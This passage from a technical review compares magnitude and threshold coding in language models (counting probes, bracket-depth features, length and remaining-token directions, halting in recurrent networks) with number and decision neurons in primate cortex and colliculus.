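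A probe can often recover the right count when a model gives the wrong one. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models for the number of items in lists of 3 to 15. Probes gave the right count for 85% to 96% of the lists that a model miscounted. The wrong answers also don't look like noise on a magnitude direction. On lists of common words, Qwen2.5-32B tends to replace odd counts with even ones, so it was always right for 10 items but right only 5% of the time for 11.

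The probes failed on counts outside the range they were fitted to, though they should have worked there if the counts were evenly spaced along a straight line. Ait Hou and colleagues also steered the models with differences between average vectors, which corrected some odd counts but introduced errors in even counts.

None of these studies reports a unit that switches at a particular count, and their tasks don't require one, because the answer is the exact number. Asking whether a list has more than ten items would be a better test. A model with a rough magnitude direction could answer this question for many lists it can't count exactly.

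### Brackets, indentation and tables

Sparse features for nesting depth include some whose activity rises with depth and some whose activity peaks at a particular depth. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, Python indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in powers of ten. For two Gemma-2 models, they took the 20 features whose average activity varied most with each quantity. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean activity, and monotone if its tuning curve rose or fell more or less throughout.

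| Quantity | Selective, Gemma-2-2B | Monotone, Gemma-2-2B | Selective, Gemma-2-9B | Monotone, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Indentation | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Table row | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Size of number | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

These figures come from the layer with the most selective features, so they may understate how common monotone features are in other layers. But no feature was monotone in the size of numbers at any of the four layers examined.

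A feature can be both monotone and selective, so a selective feature isn't necessarily place-coded. Bracket depth ran from 0 to 10. A threshold feature that is equally active at depths 8, 9 and 10 and inactive at lower depths has a peak 3.7 times its mean, so it would get both labels. If its threshold were at depth 4, it would be only monotone.

In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature responds sharply at depth 0, another rises with depth, and a third peaks at the greatest depth. The depth-zero feature is the closest to a threshold unit, but a place-coded unit and a threshold unit are indistinguishable at the end of a range, since "depth equals 0" and "depth is less than 1" are the same test. This test would also be useful for closing brackets. But the feature was also among the top 20 for other quantities, again responding mainly to zero, and Bassi and Tomar think it detects the beginning of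 a structure.

The evidence that bracket depth has a magnitude direction is weak. Linear probes fitted the training tokens almost perfectly but classified only 53% to 57% of new tokens correctly, compared with about 9% by chance. Bassi and Tomar attribute this to shortcuts, since some bracket tokens are more common at certain depths.

They also report that a single component accounts for more than 90% of the variance between the average vectors for each depth. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and depth 0 stands apart. If all the depths other than 0 were at one point, a single component would account for all of the variance without separating those depths from one another.

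Much of this arrangement is present in the embedding layer, before any attention. A token's vector there depends only on the token, so it can't encode the true depth, which depends on all the earlier brackets.

Other quantities were easier to read. The probes were right for about 94% of indentation levels, at least 98% of table columns and 75% to 82% of table rows. For the size of numbers, the best R² was between 0.54 and 0.69, so a roughly increasing readout exists even though no single feature is monotone. The lack of a monotone feature is not very surprising, because a direction active for almost every number isn't sparse, and a sparse dictionary tends to split it across several features. Heinzerling and Inui found their monotone directions by regression instead.

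To test the codes, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's projection onto the top three components with the projection of a token that had a different value. This reduced the probes' accuracy at least 28 times as much as the same replacement along random directions did. They didn't measure the models' output, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would close brackets or indent code differently.

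### Coordinates that change the length of a summary

A language model ends its answer by producing an end-of-sequence token, and learning when to produce it seems to be one reason networks track length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that networks trained to predict this token organised their hidden states by length, while otherwise identical networks trained without it did not.

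*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations while models summarised sentences, then trained a small network to predict from them how many tokens the model had written so far. Predictions were usually most accurate from the second layer's attention output, with an R² as high as 0.99. Attention in the first two layers also builds the count in wrapped text.

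Each of the 5,120 coordinates of this output in Llama-2-13B-Chat holds much less information. The best one reached an R² of 0.38 when the prompt gave the desired length and 0.11 when it did not. These are coordinates of a vector that the layer adds to the stream, and they have no nonlinearity, so none of them can be a threshold unit by itself.

Scaling the coordinates did change the output. In one example, the model's summary had 7 words. It grew to 19 words when Moon and colleagues multiplied the ten coordinates most related to length by −10, and shrank to 6 when they multiplied them by 10. Scaling the ten least related coordinates changed nothing.

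Suppose these coordinates are proportional to the number of tokens written and the model stops when they reach a fixed threshold. Multiplying them by 10 should then cut the output length by a factor of ten, and multiplying them by −10 should keep the model from stopping at all. The observed effects are much smaller, so other signals must contribute to the decision to stop.

Positive scaling factors did not shorten summaries when the prompt gave less information about length. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values, scaling had little effect until the models were fine-tuned on the task.

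### A direction for the tokens that remain

*LARFT* (2026) fitted probes for response length at the first and last tokens of a response. It found that shallow layers already contain the length so far, while the length of the coming response becomes readable only around layer 10.

The remaining length is a convenient quantity for a threshold neuron, because the threshold is zero whatever the target length.

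Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, fitted linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining and compared them with two simpler predictors. One always gives the dataset's median. The other estimates the total length at the end of the prompt, then counts down by one per token. The table shows the average errors, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Median | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
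|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across three models and seven datasets, the probe beat the median in all 20 combinations tested and beat the countdown by more than one token in 13. The stream therefore often gains information about the remaining length as the model writes. Some error is unavoidable, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary in length. On GSM8K, Llama's answers were about 35 tokens longer or shorter than the typical answer to the same question.

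An error of 37 tokens is too large to pick the exact stopping token, though the error is averaged over the whole answer and could be smaller near the end. The direction also depends on the task. Probes trained on the two counting tasks never beat the median on ordinary language, while those trained on ordinary language beat it on 29 of 44 other datasets.

In Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K, the probe's estimate rose by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", which often precedes a self-correction. At comparable tokens it fell by 0.7. The model's activations may have encoded that more work was coming, but Merzouk and colleagues point out that a large probe weight on the word itself would produce the same jump.

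They also steered Llama by adding multiples of the probe's direction to the stream at layer 24. Steering one way cut the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and steering the other way raised it to 283. Steering at layers 8 and 16 gave erratic results, and at layer 8 a push towards longer answers made them shorter. They did not test random directions for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction.

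Steering could also make the model explain more or less without moving any stopping point. The lengths of individual answers could help distinguish these possibilities. If the model stops when a linear readout reaches zero, and the readout falls by a fixed amount per token, steering should change the lengths of short and long answers by about the same number of tokens. A change in how much the model explains would probably affect long answers more.

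### Stopping without a threshold neuron

None of this work identifies a neuron in a language model that triggers stopping when a length passes a threshold. The closest evidence comes from the three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that also detect where a repeated string should end. When Dunefsky and colleagues asked the model for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope", the heads' combined output grew smoothly as the end approached. They did not trace how later layers turn this signal into the final word.

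A model may not need a threshold neuron to stop generating, because choosing the next token already involves comparing scores. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, it stops as soon as the end token's score exceeds all the others. Each difference between two scores is a linear readout of the final vector, so a magnitude direction could gradually raise the end token's score above the rest without any neuron switching on.

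*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) studies small recurrent networks that had learned to copy eight symbols two, three or four times and then produce the end token. In networks with a tanh nonlinearity, the hidden state depends on the number of steps remaining and hardly at all on the number of copies requested. After Dräger subtracted the average state for each symbol, a linear readout from two dimensions predicted the remaining steps with an R² between 0.73 and 0.98.

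Changing this state changed when the network stopped. At the boundary between two copies, Dräger applied a fitted transformation that moved the state to where it would be with one fewer copy remaining. The network then stopped one copy early and reproduced the whole shortened sequence correctly in 94% of cases. Adding only the average change for that point in the task worked in 73% of cases, so a fixed shift accounts for much of the effect.

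Dräger's linear state space models, which are recurrent networks without a nonlinearity in the state update, solved the same task differently. Their state consists of 64 pairs of numbers that rotate at fixed rates. The pairs' contributions to the end token's score largely cancel during copying and add together when the model should stop. This resembles a place code built from sine and cosine waves, in which the sum peaks at one value. When Dräger rotated each pair by a different amount, the models still copied the symbols almost perfectly but stopped at the right step in less than 5% of cases.

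These models also have a magnitude direction for the number of copies. Dräger started from a request for three copies and added multiples of one fixed vector to the state at the first output step. The models then produced the intended one, two, four or five copies and stopped correctly in 91% to 98% of cases, although they had never been trained to produce one or five. So a magnitude direction sets the number of copies at the start, and a code made of waves then determines when to stop.

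The closest thing to a trigger is in an older recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU). In *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a GRU to write a line of text with a given word at a given position. For each word, about 20% of the neurons act as counters. Their values start lower if the target position is later, rise at a nearly constant rate, and reach the same level one step before the target, so the network can use one fixed threshold for every position. When the counters reach that level, a second group of neurons changes sharply, and the word appears at the next step.

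Lee and colleagues tested both groups of neurons by overwriting their values. When they gave the counters their values from one to three steps earlier, the word was delayed by the same number of steps in about 99% of cases. When they gave the second group its trigger-step values up to four steps too soon, the word appeared early in at least 90% of cases on the Gutenberg dataset of books. These tests changed whole groups, so they don't show that any single neuron applies the threshold. The network was also placing a word within a line, which is a different task from deciding when to stop.

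## Monotone firing rates in primate cortex

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, is the nearest equivalent of an artificial neuron's activation. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, recorded 57 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of two monkeys, a part of parietal cortex that helps direct eye movements.

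On each trial, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots appeared for 400 milliseconds inside the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field it responds to. To get its reward, the monkey then had to look at a target on the opposite side of the screen, and it could ignore the dots.

The number of dots affected the firing of 35 neurons (61%), and 30 of these fired most for either the smallest or the largest number. If preferences had been random, about 14 would have done so. In a regression on the logarithm of the number, firing rates rose with number in 14 neurons and fell in 17. From 2 to 32 dots, the rising group gained about 22 spikes per second and the falling group lost about 20.

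Reward and surprise don't explain this. In each block, half of the trials showed one standard number and earned 0.10 ml of fluid, while the other numbers were rarer and earned 0.15 ml. The standard changed between blocks, so Roitman and colleagues could compare responses to the same number when it was common and when it was rare. In 34 of the 35 neurons, the effect of number did not depend on the standard. The researchers also varied the dots' total area, size, density and colour. Of these, only colour affected the 14 neurons tested with all the controls mixed together, and the effect of number remained after accounting for colour.

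Roitman and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the falling neurons. LIP neurons signal plans to look somewhere, and with more dots to look at, the plan to look at any one of them may weaken. At the start of each response, the falling neurons also fired more for larger arrays, and this pattern reversed only after 40 to 60 milliseconds. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* similarly found rising and falling neurons in a visual area, and the falling ones carried information about number markedly later than the rising ones. The falling response may therefore need an extra step, such as inhibition from rising cells.

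### Neurons that prefer one number

Other recordings, mostly from prefrontal cortex and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), which is close to LIP, found cells that look place-coded. In one such study, which Roitman and colleagues describe, monkeys matched arrays of one to five dots. About 20% of parietal neurons, including 10 of 77 in LIP, responded to number, each responding most to a particular number. Roitman and colleagues suggest the study found few such cells in LIP because its dots were near the centre of gaze, while LIP neurons mostly respond further out. The dots' position could explain the low count, but not why the tuning curves had peaks.

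Testing only one to five items can hide the difference between the codes, because the firing rate of a neuron that prefers 8 would seem to rise steadily. But peaks also appear over wider ranges. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* (Nieder, 2017) shows a prefrontal neuron that responded most to 6 when tested with 1 to 30 dots. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* describes similar neurons in surgical patients, each preferring one number between one and five.

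*Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder, 2026) extended this to planned actions. Two monkeys saw one to five dots, or the matching numeral, and after a delay had to release a handle that many times. They were right on 61% and 56% of trials. During the delay, 85 of 247 VIP neurons (34%) responded to the number but not to whether it had appeared as dots or a numeral. Seidler and colleagues assigned each neuron the number at which it fired most.

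### Are the peaks real?

Chen and Verguts ran their simulation, in which noisy monotone cells seemed to prefer middle values, in response to earlier recordings from monkeys with no number training. Most number-selective neurons in those recordings preferred 1 or 5. Among the rest in VIP, 4 was the most common preference, followed by 3 and then 2. The simulation reproduced this order because 4 is the closest value to 5 on a logarithmic scale, so when noise shifts a rising cell's apparent maximum away from 5, it most often shifts it to 4.

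We can apply the same idea to the 2026 data. The second row of this table shows what to expect from 60 falling and 25 rising cells with the tuning curves and noise that Chen and Verguts used for VIP:

| Preferred number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seidler and colleagues, observed neurons | 40 | 15 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| Noisy monotone cells, expected | 38 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 16 |

The proportions of falling and rising cells were chosen to fit, so the match is not evidence that the cells are monotone. But it shows that a count of preferences can't rule out monotone cells.

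Checking whether each neuron's preference repeats is more informative. Seidler and colleagues split the trials in half and found consistent tuning curves and preferred numbers across the two halves. Random noise would rarely produce a false peak in the same place twice, so at least some of these neurons probably prefer middle values. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, a recent review, also concludes that evidence for number-tuned cells is accumulating, though it acknowledges the monotone cells.

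Primate cortex may use both codes, depending on the task. Nieder argues for this because monkeys that judge which of two vibrations is faster have monotone cells, while monkeys that match numbers have tuned ones. Whether the quantity is discrete or continuous doesn't seem to explain the difference, because monkeys that match the spacing of visual stripes, which is continuous, also have tuned cells. Salinas's theory would also predict that the code depends on the task, since the two tasks require different responses downstream.

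The number experiments fit this explanation less well. Nieder notes that tuned cells occur in monkeys with no number training, and that training makes prefrontal cells more selective without changing the code. Roitman's monkeys didn't have to compare or match numbers either, yet their LIP cells were monotone. The brain area, rather than the task, could explain the difference. Chen and Verguts add that the number of dots predicted the reward in Roitman's experiment, so the monkeys may have learned to attend to number.

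Nieder proposes a direct test. Monkeys trained to report which of two displays has more dots should have monotone cells, and monkeys trained to match vibration frequencies should have tuned cells. When he wrote, nobody had tried both tasks with the same quantity.

### Building number cells from monotone ones

Two models of number perception use both codes in sequence. In Dehaene and Changeux's model, as Roitman and colleagues summarise it, every object produces the same amount of activity, whatever its size and position. Summation units add up this activity, and numerosity units then respond to particular numbers according to which summation units have exceeded their thresholds. Verguts and Fias's model has hidden units whose activity rises or falls with number, and its output units add and subtract this activity to pick out each number.

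This is the earlier bump construction, in which a unit for 3 subtracts the activity of cells that switch between 3 and 4 from that of cells that switch between 2 and 3. If the monotone cells respond on a logarithmic scale, bumps of equal width on that scale cover more numbers when they are centered on larger ones. A bump that extends by a factor of 1.5 on either side covers 2 to 4.5 when centered on 3, and 20 to 45 when centered on 30. This would help explain why animals confuse large numbers more often than small ones.

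The monotone cells' responses can't all be linear, because any weighted sum of linear responses is also linear. Some stage must have responses that bend at different values. A straight line fits the average response of Roitman's rising neurons about as well as a logarithm does, but averaging cells with different thresholds would also give a smooth curve, so the average doesn't show whether single cells have the bends that the models depend on.

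The timing is compatible with this order. In LIP, the rising neurons' responses to most neighbouring pairs of numbers differed within about 40 milliseconds of the dots appearing. In the VIP neurons from Seidler's study, selectivity for dots began after a median of 250 milliseconds. But the tasks and methods differed too much for a close comparison, and neither experiment shows that LIP provides input to the tuned cells.

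Human brain scans suggest a similar sequence at a larger scale. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* compares number-tuned responses in association cortex with responses to image contrast in early visual cortex. Contrast usually increases with the number of items, so the early signal could be a monotone input from which later areas derive number.

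### What adaptation reveals

After looking at many large groups of dots, people underestimate the number of dots in the next one. This effect can help distinguish the codes without recording from cells. Aulet and Lourenco (2023), in *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity*, showed people a series of arrays with 50 dots each, then asked them whether a new array in the same place had more or fewer dots than one elsewhere.

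If the brain has only two pools of cells, one that prefers small numbers and one that prefers large ones, adapting to a middle value such as 50 should either have no effect, because both pools tire about equally, or shift all estimates in the same direction, because one tires more. With several pools that prefer different numbers, those near 50 should tire most, which would push other estimates away from 50. Aulet and Lourenco observed this push away from 50. People underestimated arrays of 10 to 50 dots and overestimated arrays of 50 to 250.

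Threshold units wouldn't produce this pattern with a simple readout. Suppose adaptation weakens every unit that is active at 50 dots by the same fraction, and the perceived number depends on the total activity of the rising units minus that of the falling units. An array of 100 dots would activate all the weakened rising units but only some of the weakened falling ones, so the estimate would be too low. If thresholds were spread evenly on both sides of 50, estimates would move towards 50.

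However, the experiment had only eight participants, four for the smaller arrays and four for the larger ones. The significance tests for the two shifts treated the 81 number pairs in each condition as separate observations, so they don't measure how much the effect varies between people. Total area and density also rose with number. The effect may even begin before any number code, because *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* reports a change in early visual areas.

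### Comparing two vibrations

To compare two vibrations felt one after the other, the brain must remember one magnitude and test another against it. Brody, Hernández and colleagues (2003), in *Timing and Neural Encoding of Somatosensory Parametric Working Memory*, trained five monkeys to feel two vibrations on a fingertip, usually three seconds apart, and report which had the higher frequency. In 557 of 1,379 prefrontal recordings (40%), the firing rate during the delay rose or fell as the first frequency increased. Cells of both types were intermixed in the same hemisphere.

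The experimenters concentrated on cells that seemed to respond to the task, so the 40% is not an estimate for prefrontal cortex as a whole. Their statistical test looked for monotone responses, so it did not count peaked ones.

In 126 neurons, the signal lasted throughout the delay. A straight line best fit the curves of 54 of these neurons, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, best fit those of the other 72. Most sigmoids had midpoints near 23 pulses per second, in the middle of the tested range of 10 to 34. The typical sigmoid was close to straight over a span of 13 pulses per second, just over half the range. Only nine neurons had a best fit that resembled a step.

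These neurons are more like many noisy copies of one magnitude direction, some with the sign reversed, than a thermometer code, which would have sharp steps at many different frequencies. Nieder describes a related part of the frontal lobe where almost half of the task-related cells responded to the frequency of both touch and sound. The firing rates of almost half of those cells rose or fell in the same way for both, so a single readout could serve both senses.

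When the second vibration arrives, some neurons combine it with the first. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* gives the firing rate of cells in secondary somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch, as

rate = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + constant,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two frequencies. The weights a₁ and a₂ change over time, and for much of the response a₁ = −a₂, so the rate depends only on f₂ − f₁. This is the difference that the comparison neuron ReLU(a(x − y)) reads, with one of the two numbers supplied by memory. According to *Spatial and temporal influences on discrimination of vibrotactile stimuli on the arm*, about 20% of the recorded cells in this area respond in proportion to the difference, but cells in primary somatosensory cortex do not.

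These cells' firing rates change gradually with the difference rather than switching at zero, so the cells don't apply the threshold. Their rates are closer to the readout that a ReLU takes as input than to the ReLU's output.

### A threshold on parietal activity

Decision experiments provide better evidence for the threshold. In a common task, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, some of which drift left or right together, and looks at one of two targets when it has decided on the direction. Standard models assume the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a fixed level. LIP neurons seem to represent this total, because they reach about the same firing rate just before the eye movement whether the motion was weak or strong.

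Averages over many trials can't show whether activity accumulates within each trial. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues therefore recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time and combined their activity into one weighted sum (*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, 2024). On single trials, this sum rose and fell as a running total of noisy evidence would, and it predicted both the monkey's choice and its timing.

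Weights fitted to the activity 450 milliseconds after the motion began predicted the choice at nearby times almost as well as weights fitted separately for each time. A plain average over the neurons with one of the targets in their receptive fields (9% to 21% of the sample) gave a very similar signal. The total therefore lies along a direction that a later neuron could read with positive, nearly equal weights.

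That later neuron may be in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that triggers eye movements and receives input from LIP. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* describes an earlier proposal that collicular cells burst when excitation from gradually rising cortical activity exceeds a threshold. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues tested this in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) by recording from both areas at once. LIP activity drifted, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts, the largest of which began about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement.

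They then injected a small amount of muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into the colliculus on one side. If the colliculus applies the threshold, this should raise it for choices towards the opposite side. The monkeys made fewer such choices, took longer to make them, and became more sensitive to weak motion, as they would if they were waiting for more evidence. Fitting a decision model to their behaviour gave a threshold increase of 32%, compared with 7% after injecting salt water. Explaining all of the bias also required a shift in the model's evidence.

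After the injection, LIP activity shortly before the end of the decision rose from about 21 to about 26 spikes per second, as expected if the threshold were higher. In a ReLU neuron, a higher threshold would correspond to a more negative bias with the same input weights.

The colliculus may use more than the current firing rate in LIP. Stine and colleagues measured how well signals from LIP distinguished the moment a decision ended from other moments. The separation was 1.29 for the firing rate, 0.81 for its speed of change, and 1.62 for a weighted sum of the two, where 0 means no separation. Speed of change is the difference between the rates at two moments, so the best predictor is still a linear readout, but it combines the same population's activity at different times. Bursts without an eye movement occurred on about 10% of trials, so crossing the burst threshold doesn't always end the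 decision.

The brain may also make a decision more cautious by changing the signal that approaches the threshold, even though moving the threshold by changing a bias would be enough. Stine and colleagues mention earlier experiments that encouraged animals to take their time. In these, LIP activity at the end of the decision did not change, and activity in a frontal area changed in the opposite direction from the change after muscimol.

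### One decision, two directions

In the usual task, one eye movement reports both that the monkey has decided and what it chose. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated these two reports in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*. Their monkeys first looked at a neutral target to end the decision, and only later looked at a target that indicated their choice.

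LIP then represented the two reports along almost perpendicular directions, with cosines of 0.014 and 0.017 in the two monkeys. Mostly different neurons contributed to each. But the timing of the first eye movement still depended on the accumulated evidence, and fluctuations along the choice direction predicted later fluctuations along the ending direction.

A single ReLU on the evidence could not decide when to look at the neutral target. If x is positive for evidence of upward motion and negative for downward motion, the decision should end when x exceeds c or falls below −c. This takes two neurons,

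ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(−x − c).

If separate populations handle choosing and ending, such a step could occur between them, and So and colleagues suggest that a burst in the colliculus could open the route. They don't test this circuit, and a correlation over time can't establish it.

None of these experiments shows a cell applying a threshold to the number of dots. The nearest example is in toads, whose calls consist of repeated sound pulses. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* (Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara, 2021) describes midbrain neurons that the first pulse inhibits and later pulses gradually excite, until the cell fires after a certain number. The cell fires only if the pulses have the right spacing, so Lorenzi and colleagues doubt that it is counting.

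### Why cortex needs pools and pairs

It makes little difference which coordinates of a language model's residual stream hold a magnitude. Individual cells matter more in cortex because their firing rates can't be negative. Once a cell stops firing, it can't signal any further decrease, whereas a projection in the residual stream can keep falling below zero.

A ReLU neuron can test for n < c by putting negative weights on a magnitude direction. But cortical cells that project to other areas mostly excite their targets, so a distant neuron that should fire for small numbers needs either inputs that grow as the number shrinks or an inhibitory cell in between. Cells whose firing rates fall as the number grows can provide those inputs.

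Pooling is necessary because single cells are noisy. Chen and Verguts took the curve 40.2 + 9.01 log n from an earlier fit to Roitman's data. With natural logarithms, it gives about 59 spikes per second for 8 dots and 65 for 16, or roughly 24 and 26 spikes over 400 milliseconds. If the variance of the spike count equals its mean, as is roughly true of many cortical cells, the standard deviation is about 5 spikes. A threshold midway between the two counts would then be wrong 40% of the time for one cell, but only 5% of the time for the average of 43 independent cells.

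Real cells share some of their noise, and averaging can't remove the shared part. Steinemann and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.067 between LIP neurons that responded to the same target. If Roitman's rising cells were equally correlated, the error could not fall below 17%, however many cells the brain averaged.

Subtracting the firing rates of cells that fire less as number increases from those of cells that fire more can get past this limit. Noise that raises the rates of both groups cancels, while the effects of number add. The cancellation is complete only if cells in different groups share as much noise as cells in the same group, which these studies did not measure. Tilting a language model neuron's weights away from interfering directions has a similar effect.

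The prefrontal cells in the vibration task also changed their rates during the delay, even though the remembered frequency stayed the same. In Brody and colleagues' example, 11 spikes per second stood for the lowest frequencies in the third second of the delay, but not necessarily at other times. The typical cell with a linear response changed by 0.32 spikes per second for each extra pulse per second, so a drift of 3 spikes per second would shift the frequency matching a fixed threshold by more than 9 pulses per second, over a third of the tested range. Normalisation can shift a threshold in a language model in much the same way. If the rising and falling cells drift together, subtracting one group from the other again solves the problem. Otherwise, the readout must account for the elapsed time, and Brody and colleagues suggest that the drift itself could supply that information.

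A transformer neuron applies its threshold once per token, to what the earlier layers have computed, whereas the colliculus can apply the same test continuously to a changing signal from LIP. The closest artificial counterpart is the recurrent network described earlier, whose counters rise step by step to a fixed level.
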